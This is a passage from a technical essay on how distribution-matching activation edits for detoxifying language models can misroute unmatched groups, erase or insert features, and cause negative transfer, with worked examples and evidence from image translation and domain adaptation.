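| 0.4 / 0.6 | +1.8 | +1 | −5 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | +1 | +1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | +1 | −0.33 | −5 | −0.6 |
| 0.625 / 0.375 | +1 | −0.67 | −5 | −0.7 |

With shares of 0.625 and 0.375, the target has complaints and questions in the same ratio as the source (5 to 3). This is arguably the most natural case, because civil and toxic writers then discuss the same things equally often, and the only difference is that some toxic writers make threats. Full matching would move both A and B by +1 if there were no threats, but with them B moves by −0.67, so the whole error comes from the unmatched mass. The errors in the top row have a second cause, since the target there has so many civil questions that some complaints would have to become questions even without the threats.

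Similar splits occur with real images. Eyring, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Unbalancedness in Neural Monge Maps Improves Unpaired Domain Translation*, fitted a map from handwritten digits to letters. Because the shares of similar shapes differed between the two sets, the map split the 8s between B and O and the 1s between I and O. No shape was missing from the target, so the experiment confirms that unequal shares split groups, but it doesn't show that unmatched mass makes the shares unequal.

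In the line example, B is a single point, so a function can't send it to two places. Real groups are clouds of points, and an exact map would divide B's cloud in two, turning a third of the insulting questions into complaints and the rest into civil questions. CHaRS instead averages the plan over groups. If its routing assigns B's states only to their own cluster, they all move by −0.33 to around 3.67, which isn't near either civil group.

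Averaging within groups doesn't prevent splits when each group is a single sample. In a two-dimensional example from *InfoOT* (2022), corresponding clusters had different numbers of points in the source and the target, and the averaged map sent points from one source cluster to different target clusters. When the study added two outliers to the target, the averaged map also sent two ordinary source points to them.

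A cost that penalizes changes of content instead of distance could prevent only some of this. It could protect B in the 0.6/0.4 example, because a plan that keeps A and B whole exists there and a different cost could make it the lowest-cost plan. It could not protect a behavior whose share in the source is larger than its counterpart's share in the target, or keep the threats out of the target. *Neural Optimal Transport with General Cost Functionals* (2022) tested such a cost on images of handwritten digits. The source had two classes with half the mass each, the target had those two and a third class with a third of the mass each, and the cost rewarded the map for preserving the class. The learned map still sent part of both source classes into the third class, because each source class has to give up a third of its mass to meet the shares exactly. The extra class is in the target here rather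 than the source, but the same limit applies because a cost ranks only the plans that already satisfy the shares.

### Every plan has the same average displacement

As noted earlier, Makarov proved that the displacements Dᵢ, weighted by the source shares pᵢ, average to DiM under any plan with full row and column sums. The proof requires each center to be the mean of its group, so that the source centers sᵢ average to the source mean m and the target centers tⱼ to the target mean m′ when weighted by their shares. Starting from Dᵢ = bᵢ − sᵢ, where bᵢ is the average destination of group i:

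1. Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ − m.
2. By definition bᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼtⱼ, so the shares pᵢ cancel and Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼtⱼ.
3. Summing over the source groups first gives Σⱼ (Σᵢ πᵢⱼ) tⱼ. Each inner sum is a column sum, so it equals the target share qⱼ.
4. This leaves Σⱼ qⱼtⱼ − m = m′ − m = Δ, which is DiM.

The cost appears nowhere in these steps, and neither does the entropy setting ε. The two optimal plans above confirm the result:

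- Target shares 0.5 and 0.5: 0.5·1 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·(−5) = −0.2.
- Target shares 0.6 and 0.4: 0.5·1 + 0.3·(−⅓) + 0.2·(−5) = −0.6.

Much worse plans have the same average displacement of −0.2. With equal target shares, a completely blurred plan sends every group to the target mean of 3, with displacements of +3, −1 and −7. The plan that moves the groups farthest sends A to B′ and both other groups to A′, with displacements of +5, −3 and −9.

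The identity holds with or without clusters. For any function T that meets the pushforward condition, the average of T(x) − x is the target mean minus the source mean, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* shows in an example. Linear-AcT doesn't meet that condition, but it has the same average displacement because its intercept puts the edited mean at the target mean for any slope.

Because of this, a better plan can at best move error from one group to another. Suppose the operator wants A and B to move by +1 and the threats (U) to stay where they are. The wanted displacements average 0.5·1 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·0 = 0.8. With equal target shares, every plan gives an average displacement of −0.2, so the errors (actual minus wanted displacement, weighted by share) must add up to −1. Optimal transport puts all of this error on U, while DiM puts −0.6 on A, −0.36 on B and −0.04 on U. With target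 shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the total error is −1.4. The optimal plan puts −0.4 on B and −1 on U, while the suboptimal plan that keeps B whole puts all −1.4 on U.

"At best" matters because only the signed total of the errors is fixed, and a poor plan can add errors that cancel. The blurred plan's errors are +1 on A, −0.6 on B and −1.4 on U, which still add up to −1. Even a total of zero doesn't guarantee that the individual errors are zero. With target shares of 0.25 and 0.75, DiM equals the wanted average of 0.8, but the optimal plan moves A by +3 and U by −5.

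The total also depends on what the operator wants for the unmatched group. If the operator is happy for threats to become civil questions, the right displacement for U is −5. With equal target shares, the errors then add up to zero, and the optimal plan has no errors at all. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, they still add up to −0.4, because B′ is too small to hold all of both B and U.

Putting the error on the threats seems preferable to spreading it over everything else. But an edit does this only if it can tell, while the model is running, which states are threats. A clustered edit blends the displacements with routing weights wᵢ(x), and Makarov derives from the identity that

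d(x) − Δ = Σᵢ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ)Dᵢ.

In the example with equal target shares, take a state from A or B and let w be the weight it gives to the threats' displacement. It moves by

(1 − w)·1 + w·(−5) = 1 − 6w.

At w = 0.1 it moves by only +0.4. Above one sixth it moves the wrong way, and at 0.2, the threats' share, it moves by −0.2, exactly as under DiM. The plan moved the threats so far that even a small weight on their cluster does a lot of damage elsewhere, so how sharp the routing is matters as much as how good the plan is. Makarov's experiments, which come later, also varied the two settings separately.

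The identity averages over the fitting data, but prompts can have a different mix. If routing is perfectly sharp, every state moves by +1 as long as no threats arrive, and the large error on U has an effect only when one does.

### Edits that match only approximately

Few edits in use satisfy the third premise. Rodríguez and colleagues require only that T#μ be approximately equal to ν, and DiM matches only the mean. One could therefore fairly object that an argument about exact matching doesn't apply to these edits. An edit that may leave mass outside the target doesn't have to turn threats into civil questions, and DiM leaves them at 9.8, almost where they started.

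What approximate matching changes is who bears the error. The threats are still in the data that determine DiM. Let m₀ be the mean of the source groups that have counterparts and s the mean of the unmatched mass. The source mean is (1 − u)m₀ + us, and therefore

Δ = (m′ − m₀) − u(s − m₀).

The first term is the DiM of the matched groups alone, and the second is the effect of the unmatched mass. In the example they are 1.5 and 0.2·(10 − 1.5) = 1.7, so the threats reverse the sign of the edit. Even the first term is larger than the correct +1, because with equal target shares the target has proportionally more questions than the source.

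A reversal needs a large or distant unmatched group. If threats were 3% of the source, they would have to lie 50 units from the matched mean to cancel a shift of 1.5. With shares that small, DiM is more likely to acquire a component pointing away from the threats, which it then adds to every hidden state, including those of harmless complaints.

Linear-AcT fails in a different way because it also fits a slope. A line through the correct pairs, 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, would have slope 1. But the sorted lists also pair the threats at 10 with a target value of 5, which flattens the slope to 0.44. The flatter line compresses the whole source, pushing A too far right and B to the left. Rodríguez and colleagues restrict the edit to values within the range of the fitting data, but this does not exclude the threats when they are part of those data.

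Three separate points are a hard case for Linear-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues report that activations mostly have a single peak in each coordinate, and they place distributions with several peaks outside their method's scope. In a single-peaked coordinate, B would probably land among common target values instead of in a gap, which reduces the risk of giving the model a vector unlike its usual activations. But this doesn't make B's displacement correct, because the threats still affect the slope and the intercept. The error also becomes harder to notice, since every edited value looks ordinary.

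Strengths above 1 also break the match, even for an edit that is exact at α = 1. At α = 3, which Makarov used, the optimal displacements from the first example would move the threats from 10 to −5, past the entire target. A would end up at 3, midway between the civil complaints and the civil questions, and B at 7, beyond both.

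## How matching erases some features and inserts others

Full matching can also change properties of a comment that have little to do with threats or other unmatched groups. If one in ten source comments warns of a danger but only one in thirty target comments does, then only one in thirty edited states can carry a warning after an exact match. The edit must remove most of the warnings, even if each has a civil equivalent.

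### The counting argument

Suppose a fixed rule, such as a linear classifier, reads an attribute from a hidden state and answers yes or no. The answer is yes for a share s of the source states and a share t of the target states. Let e be the share of all source states that lose the attribute in the move, and g the share that gain it. Afterward the attribute holds for a share s − e + g, which must equal t under exact matching. So e − g = s − t, and because neither e nor g can be negative,

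e + g ≥ |s − t|.

Matching erases the attribute from at least s − t of the states if t is below s, and inserts it into at least t − s of them if t is above s.

The loss can affect a small share of all states but most of the states that have the attribute. Eyring and colleagues report that in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 10.1% of the men wear hats but only 3.1% of the women do. An exact map from male to female faces must therefore remove the hat from at least 7% of all the men, or 69% of those who wear one. Eyring and colleagues give a rougher figure of over half.

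Here is the same calculation for a toxicity edit, with invented shares.

| Attribute | Source share s | Target share t | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1 | 0 | Every state loses it |
| Warns of a danger | 0.06 | 0.02 | 4% of states lose it, or two thirds of all warnings |
| Thanks somebody | 0.01 | 0.09 | 8% of states gain it |
| Written in English | 0.97 | 0.97 | None |

The first row is the purpose of the edit. The second and third are errors if warnings and thanks are on the list of properties to preserve.

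For an attribute with several values, such as topic, let sₖ and tₖ be the shares of value k. At most min(sₖ, tₖ) of the states can both start and end with value k, so the share that changes is at least

1 − Σₖ min(sₖ, tₖ) = ½ Σₖ |sₖ − tₖ|.

In the earlier example on a line, complaints, questions and threats had source shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and target shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At least 0.2 of the source had to change category, and changing only the threats would have been enough. But the optimal transport plan changed 0.3, because it also turned a third of the insulting questions into complaints. So optimal transport doesn't always reach the lower bound.

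### Where the bound stops applying

Even when the shares are equal (s = t), an edit can remove the attribute from some states and add it to an equal number of others. The bound also depends on the rule used to detect the attribute. A classifier may no longer detect a warning even though some trace of it still affects later layers of the model.

If an edit is inexact, t must be replaced by the edited states' actual share, which may be far from the target's. If the edited and target distributions differ by at most δ in the probability of any region, at least |s − t| − δ of the states must change. Matching only the mean does not guarantee this. Suppose a coordinate above 2 indicates a warning, 20% of the source states are at 4, the other 80% are at −1, and every target state is at 0. Both means are 0, so DiM moves nothing and every warning remains, although the target has none. Linear-AcT would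 fit a slope of zero to the same data, move every state to 0 and erase all the warnings.

So the argument applies most strongly to edits that match well, and how far it applies to a particular edit has to be measured. Most measurements so far come from image translation, where anyone can see what has changed.

### Tumors in translated brain scans

The best-known demonstration is from medical imaging. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to translate MRI images from one type, Flair, to another, T1. Both types show the same brain, so a translation should keep any tumor.

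They compared three training objectives, or losses. The first, CycleGAN, is based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real target images. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, which pushes its output distribution toward the target's. CycleGAN also trains a generator for the opposite direction and penalizes the pair if a round trip doesn't reproduce the original image. It needs no paired examples, just as most activation edits need no paired texts. The second objective, a conditional GAN, requires pairs because it shows the discriminator the source image together with the translation. The third, an L1 loss, minimizes the pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct T1 image and has no distribution-matching term.

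Cohen and colleagues had 1,700 image slices, half with tumors and half healthy. They built training sets from 1,400 of them and held out the other 300, of which 53% had tumors. They trained 33 models, one for each combination of three losses and 11 target compositions, which ranged from 0% to 100% tumor. They then used a separate classifier, about 80% accurate, to classify each translated held-out slice as tumor or healthy.

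CycleGAN's translations were classified as having tumors more often when a larger share of the target images had tumors. A model trained with only healthy target images removed tumors, and one trained with only tumor target images added them to healthy brains. Half of the source images had tumors in every case, so matching either of these targets exactly would require changing at least half of the images.

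The classifier is wrong about one time in five, so it is unreliable on any single image, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain a steady rise across 11 models. Some of the damage also doesn't show up in its yes-or-no labels. The published examples include slices that the classifier labeled correctly in all 33 translations, but even in these slices the tumors fade when the target has few tumors and grow when it has many.

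The conditional GAN's classifications were more stable, though its pixel errors still varied with the composition of the training data. The model trained with L1 loss was the least affected, but it failed to translate tumors when its training data had none. Training only on tumor images did no comparable harm to the translation of healthy ones, probably, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, because a slice with a tumor also contains plenty of healthy tissue.

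The experiment is better evidence about the effect of composition than about which loss is safest. The 11 CycleGAN settings differed only in their target images, so the tumor share in the target must have caused the change in tumors. But the two paired losses were trained with the same tumor share in source and target. With s = t, the counting argument does not require them to add or remove tumors, so part of their advantage may come from the data. Steering data are more like the CycleGAN data, because the sets are unpaired and nobody has equalized their compositions.

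CycleGAN's networks can erase a visible feature, such as a tumor, and still satisfy the round-trip penalty by hiding the information needed to restore it. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that turn a map into a satellite image and then recover the correct town names from patterns in the image too faint to see. Whether the names count as absent therefore depends on whether the test is human sight or recovery by the model. An edited hidden state could contain similar traces.

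Wu and colleagues also use the term "unmatchable" for target classes with no equivalent in the source. Here s is 0 and t is positive, the reverse of unmatched source mass, so exact matching must insert the class. In their tests, other models added false place names and highways to maps, and false tumors to brain scans. Their method separates the unmatchable information during training so that the generator doesn't have to fabricate it.

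### Attributes that change along with the intended one

An operator usually wants to change one property, but the source and target sets often differ in others too. In *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) describe this using two attributes that are independent within each domain. If the source distribution is P₁P₂ and the target distribution is Q₁Q₂, an edit to the first attribute alone should produce Q₁P₂, but full matching produces Q₁Q₂.

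They tested CycleGAN on two such problems. In one, the source images were mostly red digits on green backgrounds and the target images mostly blue digits on brown, and only the digit's color was supposed to change. Each image had its domain's usual background with probability 0.8, and otherwise one of the two background colors at random. If both colors were equally likely in that random choice, green backgrounds made up 90% of the source and 10% of the target, so an exact match must change at least 80% of the backgrounds. In the other problem, the source was men without blond hair and the target was blond women. Only gender was supposed to change, but an exact match would also make everyone blond.

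| Task | Attribute to keep | Most that exact matching could keep | Kept by CycleGAN | Kept with a corrected objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Background color | 20% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Faces | Hair color | 0% | 16.8% | 57.4% |

The digit result is close to what the bound predicts. In the faces task, CycleGAN changed most hair colors but kept more of them than exact matching would allow, so its match was inexact.

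The corrected objective no longer requires the generator to match the second attribute. With this change, the generator kept every background, so the earlier failures came from the original objective and not from a limit of the networks. The correction requires a classifier for the attribute that should change. For the figures in the last column, that classifier was trained on special data in which the two domains differed only in that attribute. Without such data, Xu and colleagues kept between 43% and 57% of hair colors, depending on how they obtained the classifier. Toxicity data seldom separate toxicity from everything that accompanies it, so a corrected activation edit would probably face the same difficulty.

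### Bigger horses, wrong letters and misplaced cells

How strongly a method matches the target affects how much it changes the input. Park, Efros and colleagues (2020) trained models to turn horses into zebras in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*. This shouldn't change the animal's size, but zebras fill 36.8% of the pixels in the training photographs on average, compared with 17.9% for horses, because they appear in more close-ups.

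Zebras filled 19% of CycleGAN's output, close to the share that horses filled in the original images. Park and colleagues' method, CUT, replaces the round-trip penalty with one that keeps each small patch of the output recognizably related to the same patch of the input, which gives it more freedom to change shapes. Zebras filled 31% of its output. CUT closed about 70% of the gap in size between horses and zebras, while CycleGAN closed about 6%.

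CUT also scored much better on image quality, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 45.5 against 77.2, where lower is better. But FID compares the statistics of translated images with those of real target images, so enlarging the horses may itself have improved the score. Any measure of closeness to the target has this weakness, including one applied to hidden states. Park and colleagues acknowledge that strong matching can paint zebra stripes on the background, but also allows the large changes in shape needed to turn a cat into a dog.

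In Eyring and colleagues' translation of digits into letters, described earlier, full matching turned some 8s into Os because the target had too few Bs. In the terms used here, it erased the shape that an 8 shares with a B and inserted a round one. They also measured FID separately for each intended pair. The exact-transport version scored 9.2 for 0 to O, 18.6 for 1 to I and 83.1 for 8 to B, the pair whose shares differed most. A version trained on random pairings of digits and letters was worse on all three, with 122.8 for 8 to B, so a better plan helps even though it can't remove the mismatch. (Relaxing the shares, which a later section covers, recovers the mapping from 8 to B.)

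In one example from biology, the right answer is known independently. Eyring and colleagues fitted a balanced map between cells from the developing mouse pancreas on two successive days. Once a cell commits to the hormone-producing (endocrine) branch, it doesn't switch to the other branch. But cells in the other branch multiply quickly, so their share was larger on the second day. The map had to match this larger share, and it filled part of the increase with an early group of endocrine cells, whose gene activity resembles that of the other branch. Only 7% of the predicted transitions for this group were correct, even though the second day's data included a proper destination for these cells.

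### Invented lights in night scenes

Insertion can also make translated data less useful than the untranslated originals. Developers of driving systems have many labeled daytime images and want to convert them into night images, keeping the labels, to train object detectors. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, found that existing image translation models add headlights, taillights and traffic signals where the daytime scene had none. They explain that lights are common in night images, so the discriminator treats them as part of the night style and rewards the generator for adding more.

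The detectors were trained on real day images plus translated ones from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and tested on 3,929 real night images. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100.

| Training images | Traffic lights | Mean of nine object classes |
|---|---|---|
| Real day images only | 8.28 | 13.75 |
| Day images plus translations by ten earlier methods | 3.45 to 6.49 | 10.67 to 15.08 |
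| Day images plus translations by Li and colleagues' method without suppression | 5.48 | 14.11 |
| Day images plus translations by their full method | 8.55 | 17.40 |
| Real night images | 11.93 | 17.86 |

For traffic lights, all ten earlier methods did worse than using no translated images. The labels come from the original day image, so an invented light has no label, and the detector presumably learns to treat things that look like traffic lights as background.

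Li and colleagues' method looks for pixels that resemble a labeled class but lie outside any labeled object. One part of the training loss penalizes these pixels directly, and another pushes their features away from those typical of real objects. The traffic-light score was 5.48 with neither part and 7.01 or 7.45 with only one, still below the score for day images alone. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence that invented objects caused much of the harm. For traffic lights, the full method's gain is 32% over the best earlier translator but only about 3% over using no translation.

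Some insertion is correct here, because cars driving at night have their lights on. The counting argument gives the minimum number of images or pixels that must gain an attribute, but not which ones should, so it doesn't distinguish a headlight correctly added to a car from one wrongly added to a wall.

### The same errors in text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence from language in *Intervention Lens*. They used a text encoder to turn short biographies from the web into one vector each, then applied the full-covariance map to make the vectors of men's biographies resemble those of women's, and vice versa. Another model turned the edited vectors back into text. The edits mostly made the intended change. Annotators judged 86% of the originally male biographies to be about women after the edit, compared with 10% before.

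The edit also often replaced "Dr." with "Ms" in biographies of doctors. Across the men's biographies, "maternal", "domestic" and "girl" became more frequent, and "prof", "enterprise" and "hardware" became less frequent. Editing in the other direction made "developer" and "managers" more common. One male lawyer's biography mentioned only "a variety of different issues", but the edited version listed several fields, including family law. A stronger edit, which pushed the vector further along the difference between the two means, made family law the main subject and added child custody.

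These changes look like erasure and insertion, but it is unclear how much of them the counting argument explains. Avitan and colleagues don't report how often each attribute occurs in the two sets of encodings, so the changes can't be compared with |s − t|. The loss of "Dr." may have a simpler cause, since "Ms" reveals gender and takes the same place in a sentence. The model that writes the text also alters details such as numbers or places on its own. To allow for this, Avitan and colleagues compare word counts in edited biographies with those in unedited ones that went through the same process, but they accept that the correction may be incomplete. Their encoder represents a whole passage, whereas activation steering edits a model while it is writing.

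Edits that don't match distributions can also cause side changes in text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) examined a model whose weights had been edited to change where it placed the Louvre. For 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, the study generated the versions that the edited model would have produced. These were generally similar in meaning to the originals but also differed in parts unrelated to the museum's location.

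Neither study edits toxic text, so the effects of matching on toxicity steering described here are an inference. Take the comment "Don't touch that wire, you idiot, it's live." A good edit removes the insult and keeps the warning. If warnings are rarer in the non-toxic target comments, a closely matched edit may move the model's state toward those of civil remarks about wiring, and the model may continue with general advice about wires without mentioning the danger. Matching might also insert features into a blunt but harmless sentence such as "The source doesn't support this claim." If the target comments contain more thanks or more talk of page formatting, the model could add a grateful tone or drift toward formatting.

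An automatic toxicity score would probably be low in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal either error. A bound calculated from averages of whole comments also doesn't apply to the single tokens that the edit acts on, most of which contain no warning on their own.

A researcher could check for such attributes before fitting an edit. For warnings, they could train a classifier to detect them from hidden states, then use it to compare the share of warnings in the source set (s) with the share in the target set (t). If the gap is large and the target contains some warnings, resampling the sets to equalize the shares would remove the forced change for that attribute. Resampling can't help when t is zero, as it is for threats.

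## Negative transfer: when alignment does more harm than no alignment

An edit that erases some warnings may still be worth using if it removes enough toxicity. Judging that requires comparing the edited model with the unedited one. Researchers in transfer learning, which reuses data or knowledge from a source domain in a target domain, use the term negative transfer when doing nothing would have been better. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines it as source data or knowledge reducing performance in the target domain, and reviews about fifty methods for overcoming it.

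### Choosing the baseline

The definition depends on what "better" refers to. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, compare a training algorithm A with itself. With S for the source data, T for the target data and R for the expected error on the target, negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)) > 0.

They call the left side the negative transfer gap. Comparing A with the best algorithm that uses only target data would be misleading, because a worse result could come from the choice of algorithm instead of the source data.

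The gap also depends on how good the baseline is. Without labeled target data, a model trained only on the target does little better than guessing, so almost any source data will help. With plenty of target labels, even a slightly different source can hurt. Studies of domain adaptation without target labels therefore usually compare against a "source-only" baseline, which is trained on the labeled source data without alignment. This comparison isolates the effect of alignment, which is also what matters for an activation edit.

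For an edit, the matching baseline is the unedited model with the same prompts and sampling settings. A comparison with DiM or with a prompt asking for politeness shows which method is preferable, but not whether the edit does harm. The test should cover each group of inputs separately:

gap(g) = L(edited model on group g) − L(unedited model on group g),

where L is a loss that counts lost content as well as toxicity. Suppose L is the share of continuations that are toxic or miss the point of the comment. On the 85% of comments that have counterparts, an edit lowers it from 40% to 25%. On the other 15%, it raises it from 30% to 60%. The average gap is 0.85·(−0.15) + 0.15·0.30 ≈ −0.08, an improvement, although the unmatched comments do far worse. Civil comments need a group of their own too, since the edit usually acts on them as well. Small groups need extra data. If threats make up 3% of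 2,000 test comments, there are only 60 of them, and the standard error of a failure rate can exceed 6 percentage points.

In practice, averages have hidden this kind of damage. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steered models mostly scored within 5 percentage points of unsteered ones on two general benchmarks, but steering made them less safe on one kind of input. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists sensitivity to individual samples and less coherent text among the known side effects of steering. It also notes that AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, tests for side effects only in instruction following and fluency. An edit that replaced warnings with fluent small talk could pass the fluency check.

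### Two exact shifts that leave no good classifier

Alignment can do harm even when it is perfect and nothing is missing from the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the source is uniform on (−1, 0), the target is uniform on (1, 2), and each point has a label.

| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
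|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to −½ | −½ to 0 |
| Target | 1½ to 2 | 1 to 1½ |

Before any alignment, the rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains perfectly. Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point aligns the domains, making both distributions uniform on (0, 1). But source points above ½ now have label 1 while target points above ½ have label 0, and below ½ the labels are reversed. Any label a classifier predicts at a given position is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source gets every target point wrong.

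Each shift adds a fixed number to every point, so it has the form of a DiM edit. *IDEEA* (2026) names this uniform shift as a central limitation of such edits. Steering normally moves only the source, so DiM would add 2 to every source point. This lands the source exactly on the target, but with every label reversed. The same shift is also the optimal transport map. The reflection x → 1 − x also carries the source onto the target and keeps every label correct, but it is not optimal because its mean squared distance is about 4.33, compared with 4 for the shift.

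Half the points in each domain of this example have label 1, so there is no unmatched mass and the counting argument doesn't force any label to change. *DIRL* (Tanwani, 2020) calls this failure cross-label matching and distinguishes it from label shift, in which the classes have unequal shares. In Tanwani's illustration, an alignment could put simulated apples where the real oranges are and still match the two distributions perfectly.

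An older guarantee limits the target error to the sum of the source error, a distance between the domains, λ*, and a term that allows for limited data. λ* is the lowest total error that any single classifier can reach on both domains. The guarantee had looked reassuring because alignment methods reduce the first two terms and assume that λ* is small. In this example, λ* is 0 before the shifts and 1 after them, so the guarantee remains true but no longer rules out any target error.

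### A lower bound on the combined error

When the label shares differ, alignment makes some error unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no labels using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance between two distributions P and Q:

d(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), with M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let Y be the true label, Z the features (or hidden states) that a classifier reads and Ŷ its answer, with subscripts s and t for source and target. If d(Yₛ, Yₜ) ≥ d(Zₛ, Zₜ), the error rates satisfy

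εₛ + εₜ ≥ ½ (d(Yₛ, Yₜ) − d(Zₛ, Zₜ))².

The proof has three steps:

1. The classifier sees only the features, so its answers cannot differ between the domains by more than the features do: d(Ŷₛ, Ŷₜ) ≤ d(Zₛ, Zₜ).
2. The JS distance obeys the triangle inequality, so d(Yₛ, Yₜ) ≤ d(Yₛ, Ŷₛ) + d(Ŷₛ, Ŷₜ) + d(Ŷₜ, Yₜ).
3. A classifier that is seldom wrong gives each answer about as often as it is true. In each domain, d(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε.

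Together these give √εₛ + √εₜ ≥ d(Yₛ, Yₜ) − d(Zₛ, Zₜ). Squaring both sides and using (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b) yields the bound.

Suppose alignment is perfect and 20% of the source has a label that none of the target has. The label's share in M is then 10%. The two KL terms are about 0.064 and 0.152, and their average is 0.108. The source and target errors must add up to at least half of that, or 0.054.

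Direct counting gives a much higher figure. Under perfect alignment, the classifier answers yes for the same share q of both domains. Its error is at least |0.2 − q| on the source and at least q on the target, so the total is at least 0.2. A classifier that always answers no has a total error of exactly 0.2. The bound from Zhao and colleagues is therefore valid but loose, and they acknowledge that it is not always the tightest. For yes-or-no labels under perfect alignment, it is never more than half the direct figure, |s − t|, because the squared JS distance is at most |s − t|. In the interval example, the bound and direct counting both give 0, although the true total is 1.

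A corollary extends the bound to cases where the source and the target undergo separate transformations. This covers steering, where the edit moves the source states but not the target states used for fitting.

### Digit classifiers that peak early

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on three collections of digit images that contain the ten digits in different proportions. They used a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains a feature extractor to produce features from which a classifier can predict the labels of source images but a discriminator cannot tell source from target. In all four adaptation tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

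This fits the theory but doesn't establish the cause, since long training can hurt accuracy for other reasons. A fall from a peak also counts as negative transfer only if accuracy drops below the baseline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) has a better control. On digits with more unequal class shares, DANN again got worse after a few passes through the data, but a version that corrected for the class shares kept improving. The unequal shares therefore probably caused most of the decline.

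### Source classes that the target lacks

Wang and colleagues show why full alignment is risky in partial domain adaptation, where the source has extra classes. DANN implicitly assumes that every source example has a target example with the same label probabilities. Because it matches the two feature distributions, even a source class with no counterpart must share its features with some target examples. The classifier then gives those examples the extra class's label. For instance, if only the source has trucks, the classifier might label some of the target's buses as trucks.

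*Soft-Masked Semi-Dual Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (Zhai, Ren and Yan, 2025) reports target accuracy on four image benchmarks. PADA extends DANN by giving less weight to source classes the target seems to lack. The paper's own method, SSOT, combines such weights with optimal transport and a cost that favors pairs from the same class.

| Benchmark | Classes, source / target | Source-only | DANN | PADA | SSOT |
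|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 31 / 10 | 87.1% | 86.5% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| ImageCLEF | 12 / 6 | 84.1% | 83.7% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| Office-Home | 65 / 25 | 61.4% | 61.7% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| VisDA-2017 | 12 / 6 | 54.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 88.5% |

Zhai and colleagues interpret the DANN results on Office-31 and ImageCLEF as negative transfer. DANN averages only 0.6 points below source-only training on Office-31 and 0.4 points below it on ImageCLEF, though it does worse on five of the six ImageCLEF tasks. On Office-Home it gains slightly on average but loses on five of 12 tasks, by as much as 4.7 points. It gains 7.6 points on VisDA, which pairs computer-generated images with real ones, so the benefit of making the domains look alike probably outweighs the harm from the extra classes.

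Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction*, and Chen and colleagues (2025) report the same source-only and DANN figures as Zhai wherever their benchmarks overlap, so neither paper adds independent evidence about the baselines. Guo and Ren's method reaches 79.2% on Office-Home and 89.3% on the VisDA task from synthetic to real images, and Chen's reaches 76.6% and 93.3%. On the VisDA task, source-only training reaches 45.3% and DANN reaches 51.0%.

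On these benchmarks, full alignment can fall below the baseline, but seldom by much. The improvement it misses is larger than that drop. PADA, which differs from DANN mainly in its weights, scores 6.2 points higher on Office-31 and 4.6 points higher on ImageCLEF. SSOT's lead is less informative because SSOT changes several things at once. High scores in this field also call for some caution, because *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) found that researchers had chosen among trained models using target labels, which the task assumes they don't have. Without those labels, accuracy could fall by up to 30 points.

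Researchers still treat missing classes as an open problem. *DeFed-GMM-DaDiL* (2026) identifies them as a cause of negative transfer even when the target population contains those classes and only the available sample lacks them.

### Reweighting the classes

If unequal shares cause the harm, one could equalize them before aligning. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give each source class y the weight

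w(y) = (share of y in the target) / (share of y in the source)

and align the reweighted source with the target. Their aim is a condition they call generalized label shift, which requires the features of each class to have the same distribution in both domains. Classes may still differ in size. Under this condition the lower bound no longer threatens accuracy, because the features can differ overall as much as the labels do. The errors then satisfy

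εₛ + εₜ ≤ 2 · (the highest error rate on any single class in the source).

Reweighting works well in the earlier example on a line, with target shares of 0.6 for civil complaints and 0.4 for civil questions. The weights for complaints, insulting questions and threats are 1.2, 1.33 and 0. The reweighted source mean is 0.6·0 + 0.4·4 = 1.6 and the target mean is 2.6, so DiM changes from −0.6 without weights to +1, the correct displacement for both complaints and questions. Optimal transport also moves both groups by +1.

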